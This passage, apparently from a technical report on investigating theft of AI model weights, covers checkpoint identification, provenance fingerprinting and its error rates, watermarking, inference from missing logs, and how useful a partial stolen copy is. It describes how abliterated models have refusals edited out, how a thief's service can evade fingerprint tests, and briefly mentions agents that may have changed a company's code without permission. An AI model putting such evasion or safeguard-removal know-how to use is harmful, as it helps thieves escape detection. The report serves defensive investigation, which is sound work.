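| Dates | Checkpoints that did not exist at the time | Usually leaves several candidates |

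An object name is a label that a person or program chose, and it can be wrong. Pythia is a family of small open models that researchers use to study training, because its developers published checkpoints from throughout each run. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a study that hashed every checkpoint before using it and found that a widely copied release of Pythia-2.8B held the same weights as another release with a different label. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found strong evidence that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model labeled "deduped" was trained on the data set that still contained duplicates. A developer's internal checkpoints may be mislabeled too, so investigators should hash the object named in the log and look up the hash.

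Investigators can use shard sizes to tell apart two models with the same total size. Software that saves a checkpoint often fills each shard with whole blocks of weights up to a limit, so the shards differ slightly in size and the last one may be much smaller. The exact sizes of a dozen shards may be enough to recognize a model's design. But successive checkpoints of one run have the same shard sizes, so if a run saved a checkpoint every day for 60 days, investigators can't tell from the sizes which of the 60 was taken.

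Lossless compression is an exception, because the size of the compressed file depends on the values of the weights. If a log records the exact size of an archive, investigators can compress the same shards from each candidate with the same program and settings, then check whether any result matches that size to the byte.

Dates are mostly useful for ruling out candidates. A checkpoint saved on day 45 can't have been read on day 41, and neither can one that a cleanup job deleted on day 40, unless another copy survived.

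In the invented case, the shards are all exactly 5 GB, so their sizes are little help in identifying the checkpoint. Someone requested shards 1 to 312 on day 41, so those requests were not for the older model, which has only 100 shards. The requests named files in the folder from which the training team starts its fine-tuning jobs. The developer reuses those file names, and replaced the files on day 36 and day 47. Since the requests did not specify a version, the store returned the one from day 36, an updated base model that had not yet had safety training. If the intruder got the other 88 shards from the same folder before day 36, those shards belong to an older version.

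### Comparing two candidates with a likelihood ratio

The read log identifies what someone read, but the intruder could still have sent out a different model. Investigators can express how strongly the evidence favors candidate A over candidate B as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if A left ÷ probability of the evidence if B left

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

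A ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not help to choose between them. All the probabilities in the next table are invented:

| Evidence | If the trillion-parameter model left | If the 250-billion-parameter model left | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A residual of about 0.5 TB | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| An unexplained read of the larger model, and none of the smaller one, in the surviving logs | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 |
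| After that read, 0.4 TB of temporary files on the same server | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The figure of 0.5 allows for a thief who read the larger model in the first 24 days or copied it from a server's cache. The 0.02 is low because the intruder would have had to read most of the larger model without sending it and get the smaller one without leaving a record, both of which are unlikely.

If investigators thought beforehand that the two models were equally likely to have been taken, the odds become 25 to 1 for the larger model, or 96 percent. If they thought the smaller model three times as likely, because it is easier to move, the odds are 25 to 3, or 89 percent. The result is also sensitive to the 0.02, which nobody can measure. If that figure were 0.1, the ratio would drop to 5, and even starting odds would give 83 percent.

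The temporary files probably add little further evidence for the larger model, even though their size fits a 4-bit copy of the 312 shards. They probably came from the read that the second row already counts, and once that read has happened, they are about as likely whichever model was taken. Multiplying ratios gives the right answer only if each one is calculated given the evidence before it.

This calculation assumes that exactly one of the two models was stolen. It can't show that a theft occurred, and an intruder with 60 days of access might have taken both.

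### Why the version matters

A manifest lists a checkpoint's files with their sizes and hashes. A lineage record shows where the checkpoint came from, including its parent, the job that made it and the settings that job used. Some developers may have to piece this together from the job scheduler and the training team's notes.

A base model and a fully fine-tuned version of it normally have the same number of files, of the same sizes, so investigators need the hashes to tell them apart. A quantized version has smaller files, and the record of the conversion job should show which checkpoint it was made from. An evaluation copy may be identical to the release and differ only in location, or it may be a separate version the developer trained for testing.

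A folder's label may not show which model was taken. Developers sometimes store a fine-tuned model as the unchanged base weights plus a small file of adjustments, called an adapter. An intruder who took only the large weight files from a folder labeled "release" would have the base model, without the safety training in the adapter.

| Version | What a thief gains |
|---|---|
| Safety-trained release | Abilities that customers already have, without the developer's monitoring |
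| Raw base model | A model with little or no training to refuse, which needs more training to follow instructions well |
| Unreleased model | Abilities that outsiders have not tested or prepared for |
| Quantized copy | Much the same as its parent, at somewhat lower quality |
| Evaluation version without refusals | A model that may already comply with dangerous requests |

Safety training gives limited protection once the weights are out, because someone who has them can edit them to disable refusals. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) includes five public models edited this way, called "abliterated" models, in its tests. For a developer deciding whom to warn, whether the stolen model was a release or a base model may therefore matter less than whether it was an unreleased model with new abilities.

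Manifests and lineage records can contain errors, and an intruder with administrator rights could have changed them. Investigators should therefore compare them with a backup and recompute the hashes from the stored files.

### If investigators obtain a suspect model's weights

A suspect model may surface on a public platform, in a seized account or behind another company's service. If investigators have its files, they first compare the hashes with those of the developer's checkpoints. A match identifies the checkpoint, but a mismatch doesn't rule out theft, because the thief may have fine-tuned or compressed the model.

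Next, investigators can measure how far the suspect's weights are from those of each candidate. Light fine-tuning moves weights only slightly, so the nearest candidate is the most likely source. If the suspect is a 4-bit copy, they can quantize each candidate in the same way before comparing. Rounding errors may be larger than the differences between two versions, but over a trillion weights they are unlikely to consistently make the wrong version look closer.

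This simple comparison can fail if the thief rearranged the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents formal tests for whether two models share an origin. One approach matches each internal unit of the first model with the most similar unit of the second. If both models descend from the same starting weights, each unit tends to match the one with the same number. If they don't, the matches are random. The test then computes a p-value, the probability that independently trained models would match at least this strongly.

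Zhu and colleagues correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models, including Llama 2 and a version of it trained on another 750 billion tokens. Their tests that give exact p-values fail if the model's units are reordered. A second kind of test still works after reordering, but its p-values are only approximate.

They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model, descends from Llama 2-70B. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) recounts that an anonymous user posted Miqu on Hugging Face in 2024, and that it turned out to be a proprietary model that its developer, Mistral, had shared privately for early access.

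#### Error rates

A high similarity score means little until investigators know how unrelated models score. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six tests, including their own, TrFP, on seven model families. Most of the tests faced 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, and all six called a pair related if it scored at least 0.5:

| Test | What it compares | Related pairs recognized | Unrelated pairs wrongly called related |
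|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive reordering | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal activity | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 100% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | How activity changes from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |

With this threshold, REEF classified every pair as related, so its result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence either way. This is partly due to a statistical bias in its similarity measure, which gave two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976 out of 1. Correcting the bias reduced that score to 0.001. After the correction, the seven unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another, probably because models that learn from similar text develop similar internal patterns. A higher threshold would help, but it could not fully separate related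 from unrelated pairs because their scores overlap.

TrFP's perfect result comes from only seven families, so its true error rate could be well above zero. It also gave scores close to 1 to all six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 that Tang and colleagues tried, a sign that it resists fine-tuning well. Investigators can therefore use it to recognize a disguised copy, but it is poor for working out which version the thief started from.

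#### Finding the parent

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for the order of versions within a family. When two teams fine-tune the same parent separately, the weights usually move in unrelated directions. From either child, however, the parent and the other child lie in roughly the same direction. To tell which of two checkpoints is the parent, the test uses a third from the same family, called a witness. For each of the two checkpoints, it compares the direction to the other checkpoint with the direction to the witness. It picks as the parent the checkpoint for which these directions are less similar.

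On 176 checkpoints from 16 families, the test picked the right parent 95.3 percent of the time with one witness. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to more than 99 percent. An AI developer keeps many checkpoints of its own that it can use as witnesses. The test also correctly ordered the models in five chains of three successive fine-tunes.

Investigators may need to know whether a thief started from the release or from the base model. If the thief started from the base, the suspect model and the release are siblings rather than child and parent. Li and colleagues found siblings harder to recognize, with an accuracy of 82.4 percent when both kinds of pair count equally. They do not claim their method works against deliberate tampering.

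A suspect model may also contain no stolen weights, because a competitor can imitate a model by distillation. In experiments on small models, with about 30 million parameters or fewer, the test in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) gave low scores to such imitations and high scores to models that inherited weights, with no overlap between the two groups. It also correctly sorted ten public Llama-style models, three related to Llama 2 and seven not. Reordering a model's units does not change its score, but the score can't show which of two related models came first.

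### If investigators can only query the model

A thief who runs a stolen model as an online service can keep its files hidden, leaving investigators with only its answers. Similar answers are weak evidence that one model was copied from another. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that independently trained models that learned from similar data can behave more alike than a model and its fine-tuned version.

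Some tests therefore look for unusual answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the developer's model answers wrongly but confidently, and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. On 770 pairs of public models, it identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

Those figures give a positive result a likelihood ratio of about 88. Even so, if investigators test 1,000 online models, one of which is the stolen one, they should expect about ten false positives, so each positive has only about an 8 percent chance of being the stolen model. Zhang and colleagues advise against using Stemma as the sole basis for an accusation.

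Published accuracy figures also depend heavily on the test conditions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports over 90 percent precision (the share of positive results that are correct) and 80 percent recall (the share of related pairs found). Li and colleagues retested its method on their own collection and got 99.3 percent precision and 91.3 percent recall. In the Stemma comparison, the same method found only 19.4 percent of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. LLMPrint, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), was originally tested on about 700 suspect models, with high detection rates and almost no false positives. In the Stemma comparison, it found 7.1 percent of related pairs.

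Much of the difference came from how the testers formatted the questions. When Zhang and colleagues used the same plain format for every model, the best of the older methods found 81.6 percent and Stemma found 89.8 percent. Before relying on any of these tests, a developer should try it on its own models in the format that the suspect service uses.

#### Identifying the version by its answers

FLIPS, a method from Richardeau and colleagues, prompts a model to write a random sequence of two symbols or words, such as "car" and "sun". Models are bad at this, and each version has its own biases. With 32 answers, FLIPS identified the right version 77 percent of the time from among 237 versions of 25 models. The versions included quantized and abliterated models, as well as the same weights with different settings.

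That result applies when the suspect is one of the versions on file, which a thief's modified copy would not be. When 10 percent of the versions were new to the method, it flagged 41 percent of the new ones as new, but only 23 percent of all the versions it flagged were actually new. Richardeau and colleagues consider this part of the problem unsolved.

A developer could measure how small a difference a query test can detect by trying it on altered copies of a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides a way to make 58 such variants, with changes ranging from minor to substantial.

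Unlike outsiders, the developer has records of the order in which its model was trained on each example. This order is useful because a model predicts recent training examples slightly better than older ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether the suspect model also predicts the later examples better than the earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model's predictions are independent of that order, so the test gives exact p-values. For more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another open model family, the p-value was at most 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. Some tests took 5 million tokens of queries. The method works best if the service reveals each token's probability, but it can also estimate these probabilities from ordinary text answers.

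The same records might help to date a stolen checkpoint, because a copy saved on day 30 can't have memorized data first used in training on day 31. For fine-tuned versions, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) relies on the fact that a model predicts the examples from its own fine-tuning unusually well, and that its descendants inherit this. By comparing how well each model predicts those examples, the method can reconstruct a family tree without access to the weights.

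A thief who runs the service can also interfere with a test. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten query-based fingerprinting methods while keeping the model useful to ordinary customers. Eight failed on every query, and the most resistant failed on 65 percent. Stemma was not among the ten, but its evaluation assumes a host who does not try to evade it. A negative result from a hostile service should barely reduce investigators' suspicion.

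### Marking each copy in advance

Fingerprints can link a suspect model to a company's model, but they can't show which of several identical copies it came from. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) makes this point about licensing. If a company gives the same weights to ten customers and one of them leaks the weights, proving that the model belongs to the company does not show which customer leaked it. The same problem arises when identical copies are stored in a training cluster, a backup and a partner's cloud.

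The company can identify which copy was stolen if it put a different watermark, a small hidden change to the weights, into each copy before the theft. If the copies were identical when one was taken, nothing in the stolen weights can show which copy they came from, even if the company marks the remaining copies afterwards.

Brown and colleagues tested a mark of this kind in one layer of a model. The mark held a 128-bit message giving a time and place, such as the data center or server. A company would need far fewer bits to number its copies. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on a data-center processor with the weights already loaded, so a company could mark each copy as it makes it.

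After the model was fine-tuned on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the mark's bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. The margin may have been narrow, because the code adds 64 check bits and can repair about seven errors, and 3 percent of a 192-bit mark is nearly six.

The test also used only light fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues used about 800 times as many tokens to repair a 1.5-billion-parameter model after compressing it. A thief who heavily compressed a model and then repaired it would subject the mark to much more change than this test did. The test also didn't cover deliberate removal. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey by Lukas and colleagues in which no watermark reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning, the removal of some of a model's weights.

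*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes another design, which marks a model by rearranging its weights. This leaves the model's answers unchanged and needs no training. Several people with differently marked copies could compare them to find the marks, so *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise to hide where the marks are. The multi-licensee method uses secret prompts to bring out the mark, but the owner has to read the mark from the model's choice of experts or from the weights. The method would therefore not help with an online service that returns only answers.

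Marking also gives each copy its own hashes for the shards that contain the mark. If the developer recorded these hashes for each copy, it could identify the copy from an unaltered stolen shard that contains the mark, without decoding the mark.

The developer in the invented case marked none of its copies. If a shard with a matching hash turned up, the developer would know which checkpoint was stolen, but not whether the thief took the shard from the object store or from a server's cache, because both hold the same file.

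## What can be concluded when logs are missing

Investigators can identify a stolen checkpoint only if they find some trace of it. If they find none, either nobody took a checkpoint or the evidence is missing.

### How records go missing

The reason for a gap matters, because some gaps have nothing to do with the intruder and others are a sign of one:

| Cause | How investigators can recognize it | Effect on a search for stolen weights |
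|---|---|---|
| Nobody turned the log on | No entries for any account | The search cannot cover that route on any day |
| The log expired | Everything before a certain date is gone | The start of the intrusion disappears first |
| The system samples | A sampling rate in the settings | Small for bulk transfers, serious for small files |
| The system dropped records under load | Jumps in sequence numbers, or markers for skipped records | Losses may be worst during a large transfer |
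| Another organization holds the records | Contracts and providers' documentation | Temporary, if investigators ask in time |
| The intruder deleted them | A gap limited to one machine or account, or an entry showing the deletion | The gap is itself a reason for suspicion |

A log collector that loses 1 percent of its records on average may lose far more during a 10-gigabit upload, so investigators shouldn't use the average to estimate losses during the busiest hours.

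Deliberately deleted logs can be useful evidence of theft. Suppose thieves delete the relevant log in 20 percent of thefts, and ordinary faults cause a similar gap 2 percent of the time. Finding such a gap would multiply the odds of theft by about ten. The factor is smaller if intruders who steal nothing also delete logs to hide how they got in.

Cloud providers keep some records that an intruder can't delete. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes the built-in list of administrative actions as immutable, and AWS counts setting up logging as one of those actions. An intruder who changes a company's logging settings should therefore leave an entry there, even if they delete the company's own logs.

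Some logs exist but are of little use. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) summarizes CISA's warning that records may arrive too late, lack key details, have unreliable timestamps or be kept only as summaries. Investigators should treat a log as missing if they can't use it to answer their question.

### How long logs last and how long intruders stay

The three largest cloud providers differ in how long they keep their logs:

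| Provider | Administrative changes | Reads of stored data, once turned on |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 90 days | As long as the customer keeps the log files |
| Google Cloud | 400 days | 30 days, unless the customer changes it |
| Microsoft Azure | 90 days | Depends on where the customer sends them |

Google Cloud does not let customers change the 400-day retention period, and Microsoft deletes its administrative log entries after 90 days. An AWS event history search covers only one account and one region, so investigators need to repeat it for each account and region the intruder could have used.

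These periods are long enough to cover a typical break-in but not many espionage cases. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. Some intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a malicious program that hides on network equipment, lasted nearly 400 days.

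The next table shows how much of each intrusion the logs would cover if someone stopped automatic deletion on the day of detection:

| Retention | 14-day intrusion | 122-day intrusion | 400-day intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100% | 25% | 8% |
| 90 days | 100% | 74% | 23% |
| 365 days | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| 400 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A developer worried about states stealing its weights should plan log retention around the 122-day figure, though half of espionage intrusions last longer than that. Keeping logs longer won't help with equipment that never recorded anything useful. Kutscher notes that espionage groups deliberately target routers and similar devices, which have little storage and can't run the usual security software.

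Estimated dwell times may also be too low. Investigators date an intrusion from the surviving evidence, so if the earliest logs have expired, they may put the start too late.

### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof that it had logged in as other people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counts 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts among the victims. The Board was a panel of officials and industry experts the US government set up to review major incidents.

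The most useful log, MailItemsAccessed, tracks access to mailboxes. At the time, only customers with a premium license got it. The US State Department had that license and had written its own alert rule, which alerted it to the intrusion on June 16. Few, if any, other victims had the log.

Microsoft turned on the log for other victims once it had identified them, but it couldn't recreate entries it had never collected. The Commerce Department therefore couldn't examine its own past activity in detail. Microsoft first told Commerce that the intruders had accessed and taken data on June 21, but audit logs it supplied later showed access from June 6. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity because the British victims lacked the log too.

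CISA imitated the intruders' method of downloading mail, using login tokens it had generated itself, and concluded that they could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed entries. Finding no suspicious entries was therefore strong evidence that the intruders had not used this method, provided the customer had the log and searched it properly, but customers without the log could not draw that conclusion.

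The start date is uncertain as well. Microsoft gave it as May 15, 31 days before the State Department first noticed anything unusual. The Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier, because logs were normally kept for 30 days. The published date may partly reflect how far back the logs went.

Nobody has established how or when the group stole the signing key. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it published the most probable one, that the key had been in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory taken when the program fails. Microsoft had no logs showing the theft and later acknowledged that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It corrected its account in March 2024.

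### How logging rules have changed

By the time the Board reported, Microsoft had stopped charging extra for detailed security logs, and the Board urged other providers to do the same. It also recommended that providers log every access to a customer's business data at no extra charge and keep the logs for at least six months by default. Cloud storage still falls well short of this because read logging is off by default.

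For systems that hold signing keys, the Board recommended keeping access logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterward. It suggested ten years or more for some valuable logs. An AI developer could likewise keep read logs for its weights for as long as the model is worth stealing.

The US government has since shortened how long its agencies must keep logs. A 2021 memorandum required 30 months for most logs, which Splunk breaks down as 12 months in active storage and 18 in cheaper, slower storage. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) replaced that rule on May 22, 2026. Agencies must now keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, with time allowed to restore them from an archive.

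Vought argued that keeping so much data was neither practical nor cost-effective for most agencies. CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) reports that government watchdogs had repeatedly found agencies missing the old targets. Nick Leiserson, a former Biden administration official quoted in the article, objected that ending the old rule before the new guidance was ready gave agencies a reason to neglect logging for six months or more.

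The new rule would cover all of a 122-day intrusion but miss the first month or so of a 400-day one, whereas the old rule would have covered both.

The memorandum is also inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its minimum requirements set six months, but "Advanced", the highest level with a deadline, requires only three. That level requires usable logs from 90 percent of the equipment in an agency's inventory, so an intruder could still use a machine in the other 10 percent.

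The deadlines run from the date CISA published its technical guidance, which *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) gives as August 20, 2026. Agencies therefore have until December 18, 2026 to reach the basic level and until July 6, 2027 to reach "Advanced". The rule applies to systems that agencies own or that others run for them, except national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. It does not cover an AI developer's own training cluster.

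### How much an empty search proves

Finding nothing is evidence against theft only to the extent that a theft would have left traces the search could find. Investigators can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong that evidence is. They start with the probability of theft before the search, called the prior, and update it by comparing how likely the search would be to find nothing if a theft had happened and if it had not.

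Consider a variant of the invented case. The intruder had access for the same 60 days, and logs again survive for days 25 to 60. This time there was no unexplained read on day 41, no sudden change in disk space and no unexplained traffic worth pursuing. The developer makes four assumptions:

- Before the search, the probability of theft was 30 percent.
- The logs cover 60 percent of the possible thefts, because they cover 36 of the 60 days.
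- A search of the logs would find 90 percent of the thefts they cover.
- If there was no theft, a search would still find something suspicious 5 percent of the time.

It is easiest to picture 1,000 breaches like this one:

| | Theft on days 1–24 | Theft on days 25–60 | No theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches | 120 | 180 | 700 |
| Search finds something | 0 | 162 | 35 |
| Search finds nothing | 120 | 18 | 665 |

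The search finds nothing in 803 of the breaches, and 138 of those are thefts. The probability of theft after an empty search is therefore 138 ÷ 803, or about 17 percent. In symbols:

probability of theft = P × M ÷ (P × M + (1 − P) × (1 − F))

- P is the prior, 0.30.
- M is the chance of missing a theft, which is 1 − coverage × detection rate, or 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46.
- F is the false alarm rate, 0.05.

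If the logs had covered all 60 days, the search would have missed only 30 of the 300 thefts, and the probability would be 30 ÷ 695, or about 4 percent.

The 17 percent figure is slightly too high because the calculation treats any search that misses a real theft as finding nothing. Such a search may still raise a false alarm about something else, and allowing for this lowers the figure to about 16 percent.

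Most of the remaining risk comes from the unlogged days. Of the 138 missed thefts, 120 happened on days 1 to 24. Even if a perfect search of the surviving logs found nothing, the probability of theft would only fall from 17 to 15 percent. The probability of a theft on days 1 to 24 would rise from 12 to 15 percent, because an empty search makes a later theft much less likely, so an early theft accounts for a larger share of the remaining possibilities.

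### Where the numbers could be wrong

#### The prior

The 30 percent is a judgment. RAND's count of one or two leaked frontier models can't supply a rate, because nobody knows how many intruders had the chance to steal a model or how many thefts went undetected. The answer depends heavily on this figure:

| Prior | After an empty search with 60% coverage | After an empty search with full coverage |
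|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 17% | 4% |
| 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 70% | 53% | 20% |

Developers can avoid arguing over the prior by reporting the likelihood ratio, which is 0.46 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.48. This search should roughly halve whatever odds of theft someone started with. The prior has to exclude anything found in the search, or investigators will count the same evidence twice.

#### The detection rate

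The 90 percent is easier to check. The developer can copy a harmless file of the same size by each route, then ask investigators who don't know when the copying happened to find it in the logs. CISA ran a test of this kind when it imitated the Exchange Online intruders. Such a test may overstate the chance of detecting a theft, because a real thief may hide the transfer better than the developer's staff do.

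#### The unlogged days

Using 36 days out of 60 as the coverage assumes that a theft was equally likely on every day. If it was twice as likely on an unlogged day as on a logged one, perhaps because the intruder took what they wanted early and kept the access for later, the result rises to 22 percent. The result falls to 11 percent if a theft was three times as likely on a logged day as on an unlogged one, perhaps because the intruder needed weeks to find the weights.

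#### Logs that fail together

Suppose two logs each miss 10 percent of thefts. If they fail independently, 1 percent of thefts will escape both. But if half of each log's misses come from faults in an archive they share, about 5 percent will escape both. In the invented case, the flow records, the storage audit trail and the saved answers are all in one archive and expire on the same date. Having three logs instead of one helps the developer detect a theft on days 25 to 60, but not on days 1 to 24.

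#### An intruder who avoids the logs

The calculation also assumes that the thief used a logged route. If half of all thieves know which routes have no logs and always use them, the probability of theft after an empty search is about 25 percent. If every thief did this, an empty search would leave the probability at 30 percent.

Espionage groups already seek out equipment with poor records, and an intruder can look up which logs a company has turned on. Checking these settings may leave no entry in Azure's administrative log, which Microsoft says doesn't typically capture reads. Investigators should therefore be more cautious about drawing conclusions from missing logs if the intruder had an administrator's account than if they had a single download link.

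### Filling a gap with other records

Investigators can reduce the uncertainty most by finding records for the missing days, even poor ones. In the variant, suppose the cloud bill would have revealed half of the thefts on days 1 to 24, mainly those of large copies. The number of missed thefts then falls from 138 to 78, and the probability of theft falls from 17 to about 10 percent. A second log for days 25 to 60 that caught nine tenths of the thefts the first log missed would lower the probability only to 15 percent.

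Network carriers' records, encryption-key logs and the intruder's own server can also outlast the main logs. AWS customers cannot exclude its key service from the 90-day event history. On day 60, that history would still include events from before the intrusion began, but the hypothetical developer has no key log there.

The invented developer did not back up its log archive. A backup made on any day from 25 to 36 would have contained all the missing records, those for days 1 to 24, because the archive always held the previous 35 days. Weekly backups would have been enough, provided that someone kept them until the alert on day 58.

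Outside records can be useful even to a victim with good logs. The State Department identified 12 compromised accounts during June 2023. It found another after investigators analyzed a server the intruders had rented, which the government obtained from the hosting company through a legal order.

### Three negative findings

"No evidence of theft", "evidence of no theft" and "unable to determine" mean different things, and a developer may need all three for a single breach:

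| Finding | When it is justified | Where it applies in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of theft | The search found nothing, however good or bad it was | The whole investigation |
| Evidence of no theft | The search would probably have found a theft, and found nothing | Logged routes on days 25–60 |
| Unable to determine | The search had little or no chance of finding a theft | Days 1–24 without other records, and removable drives on all 60 days |

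"No evidence of theft" is the weakest of the three, because it is true even if nobody kept any logs. Readers can easily take it to mean that no theft happened, so developers should always add how likely the search was to detect a theft. In the variant, that chance was 54 percent over the logged routes.

The developer can make a much stronger claim about days 25 to 60 alone. The search would have found 90 percent of thefts on the logged routes, and the probability that one happened on those days fell from 18 percent to about 2 percent. This is good evidence, but not proof, that no theft occurred.

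*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorized package had shipped, but notes that this did not mean the agents had lacked permission to change the company's code.

"Unable to determine" can be the hardest finding to publish, because customers want an answer. Microsoft's evidence about the stolen signing key supported no stronger finding, but the company still named a probable cause. The Board criticized Microsoft for leaving that statement uncorrected for six months, during which customers could have believed that the company had found and fixed the flaw.

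## What an incomplete copy is worth to a thief

In the invented case, the surviving logs show that someone read 312 of the 400 shards. If the intruder never got the other 88, the copy holds 78 percent of the weights, but it may be worth far more or less than 78 percent of a full copy. A language model passes text through a chain of layers, so the copy's value depends mainly on which parts are missing.

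### The parts of a model

A small program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The embeddings turn each number into a long list of values, which the layers modify one after another. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward block consists of experts and a router that chooses among them for each token. The output layer turns the final list of values into a score for every possible next token.

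Each layer adds to the list of values instead of replacing it:

output of a layer = its input + a correction

A model can skip a layer and still produce text, though perhaps not good text, but it needs both the embeddings and the output layer to produce any.

In the largest mixture-of-experts models, almost all the weights are in the experts. Kimi-K2 has 1,026 billion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token, according to *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025). Each token passes through 8 of the 384 experts in a layer, so the 994 billion unused weights belong to the other 376. This implies that the experts hold about 1,015 billion weights in total and the rest of the model holds about 11 billion.

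| Part | Approximate share of the weights | If a thief lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | None, a few kilobytes | The thief can infer much of it from the dimensions of the weights |
| Tokenizer | None, a few megabytes | The thief does not know which token each number stands for |
| Embeddings | 0.1% | The model cannot take in text |
| Attention blocks, routers and other shared parts | 1% | The affected layers stop working properly |
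| Experts | 99% | The router can use other experts, with some loss |
| Output layer | 0.1% | The model cannot produce text |

If the invented model has similar proportions, everything except the experts takes up about 21 GB, the size of roughly four shards. A thief missing only those 21 GB would have 99 percent of the bytes but would not have a working model.

### What 312 of 400 shards contain

Training software often has each machine save the part of the model it holds, so the files may follow the way the developer divided the model among its machines. A developer can give each machine a block of consecutive layers, a group of experts from every layer, or a slice of every matrix. The same 312 shards would then contain very different things:

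| How the developer divided the model | What is missing without the last 88 shards |
|---|---|
| By layer | Most or all of the last 18 of 80 layers, and the output layer |
| By expert | About 22% of the experts in every layer |
| By slice | About 22% of the weights in every layer, including the attention blocks |

The same applies to a copy taken from running servers. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) explains that serving software decides at startup which device holds which experts, so when a device fails, all the experts on it disappear together. An intruder who copied the memory of a few such servers would get only the experts on them.

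Investigators can find the layout in the checkpoint's index, which lists the shard that holds each matrix. The shards may not follow the order of the layers, because some software sorts names alphabetically and puts layer 10 before layer 2. In the invented case, the index shows 80 layers in numerical order, with about five shards each. Shards 1 to 312 hold the embeddings, the first 62 layers and part of the 63rd.

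### Models that lose layers

In 2024, Gromov and colleagues reported in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that some open models could lose up to half their layers with little effect on question-answering tests. The researchers chose carefully which layers to remove and briefly retrained the models afterwards.

Models with layers removed have since done much worse on tests that require long reasoning. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), the small model Qwen3-8B lost general knowledge only gradually as researchers removed layers. But its score on AIME24, a mathematics competition, collapsed with a single layer removed and was close to zero with a tenth removed.

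Retraining does not fully repair this damage. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from models with up to about 8 billion parameters, then retrained each on a single processor. A Llama model regained about 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 percent on tasks such as writing code and solving math problems.

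Retraining shortened models on grade-school mathematics, the same kind of problem used to test them (GSM8K), restored part of their lost scores. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.3 percent before it lost any layers, 0.9 percent afterward, and 51.5 percent after retraining. Qwen2.5-7B went from 89.4 percent to 2.1 and back to 65.2.

More retraining may not be enough either. Shrestha and colleagues examined a public model made by removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and retraining the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Even after some further tuning, it scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K, about half the original's score. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible. They treat the result as suggestive because the model's makers chose the layers and training data differently.

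The position of the gap matters too. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied the loss of a block of consecutive layers when machines fail during training. In models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, they could replace a lost middle block with a blend of its two neighbors and continue training. The method recovered the first and last blocks poorly, because each has only one neighbor and serves a different function from the others. It could not restore two adjacent blocks. The gap in the invented copy is harder to repair than a single middle block because it covers the last 18 layers.

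### Models that lose experts

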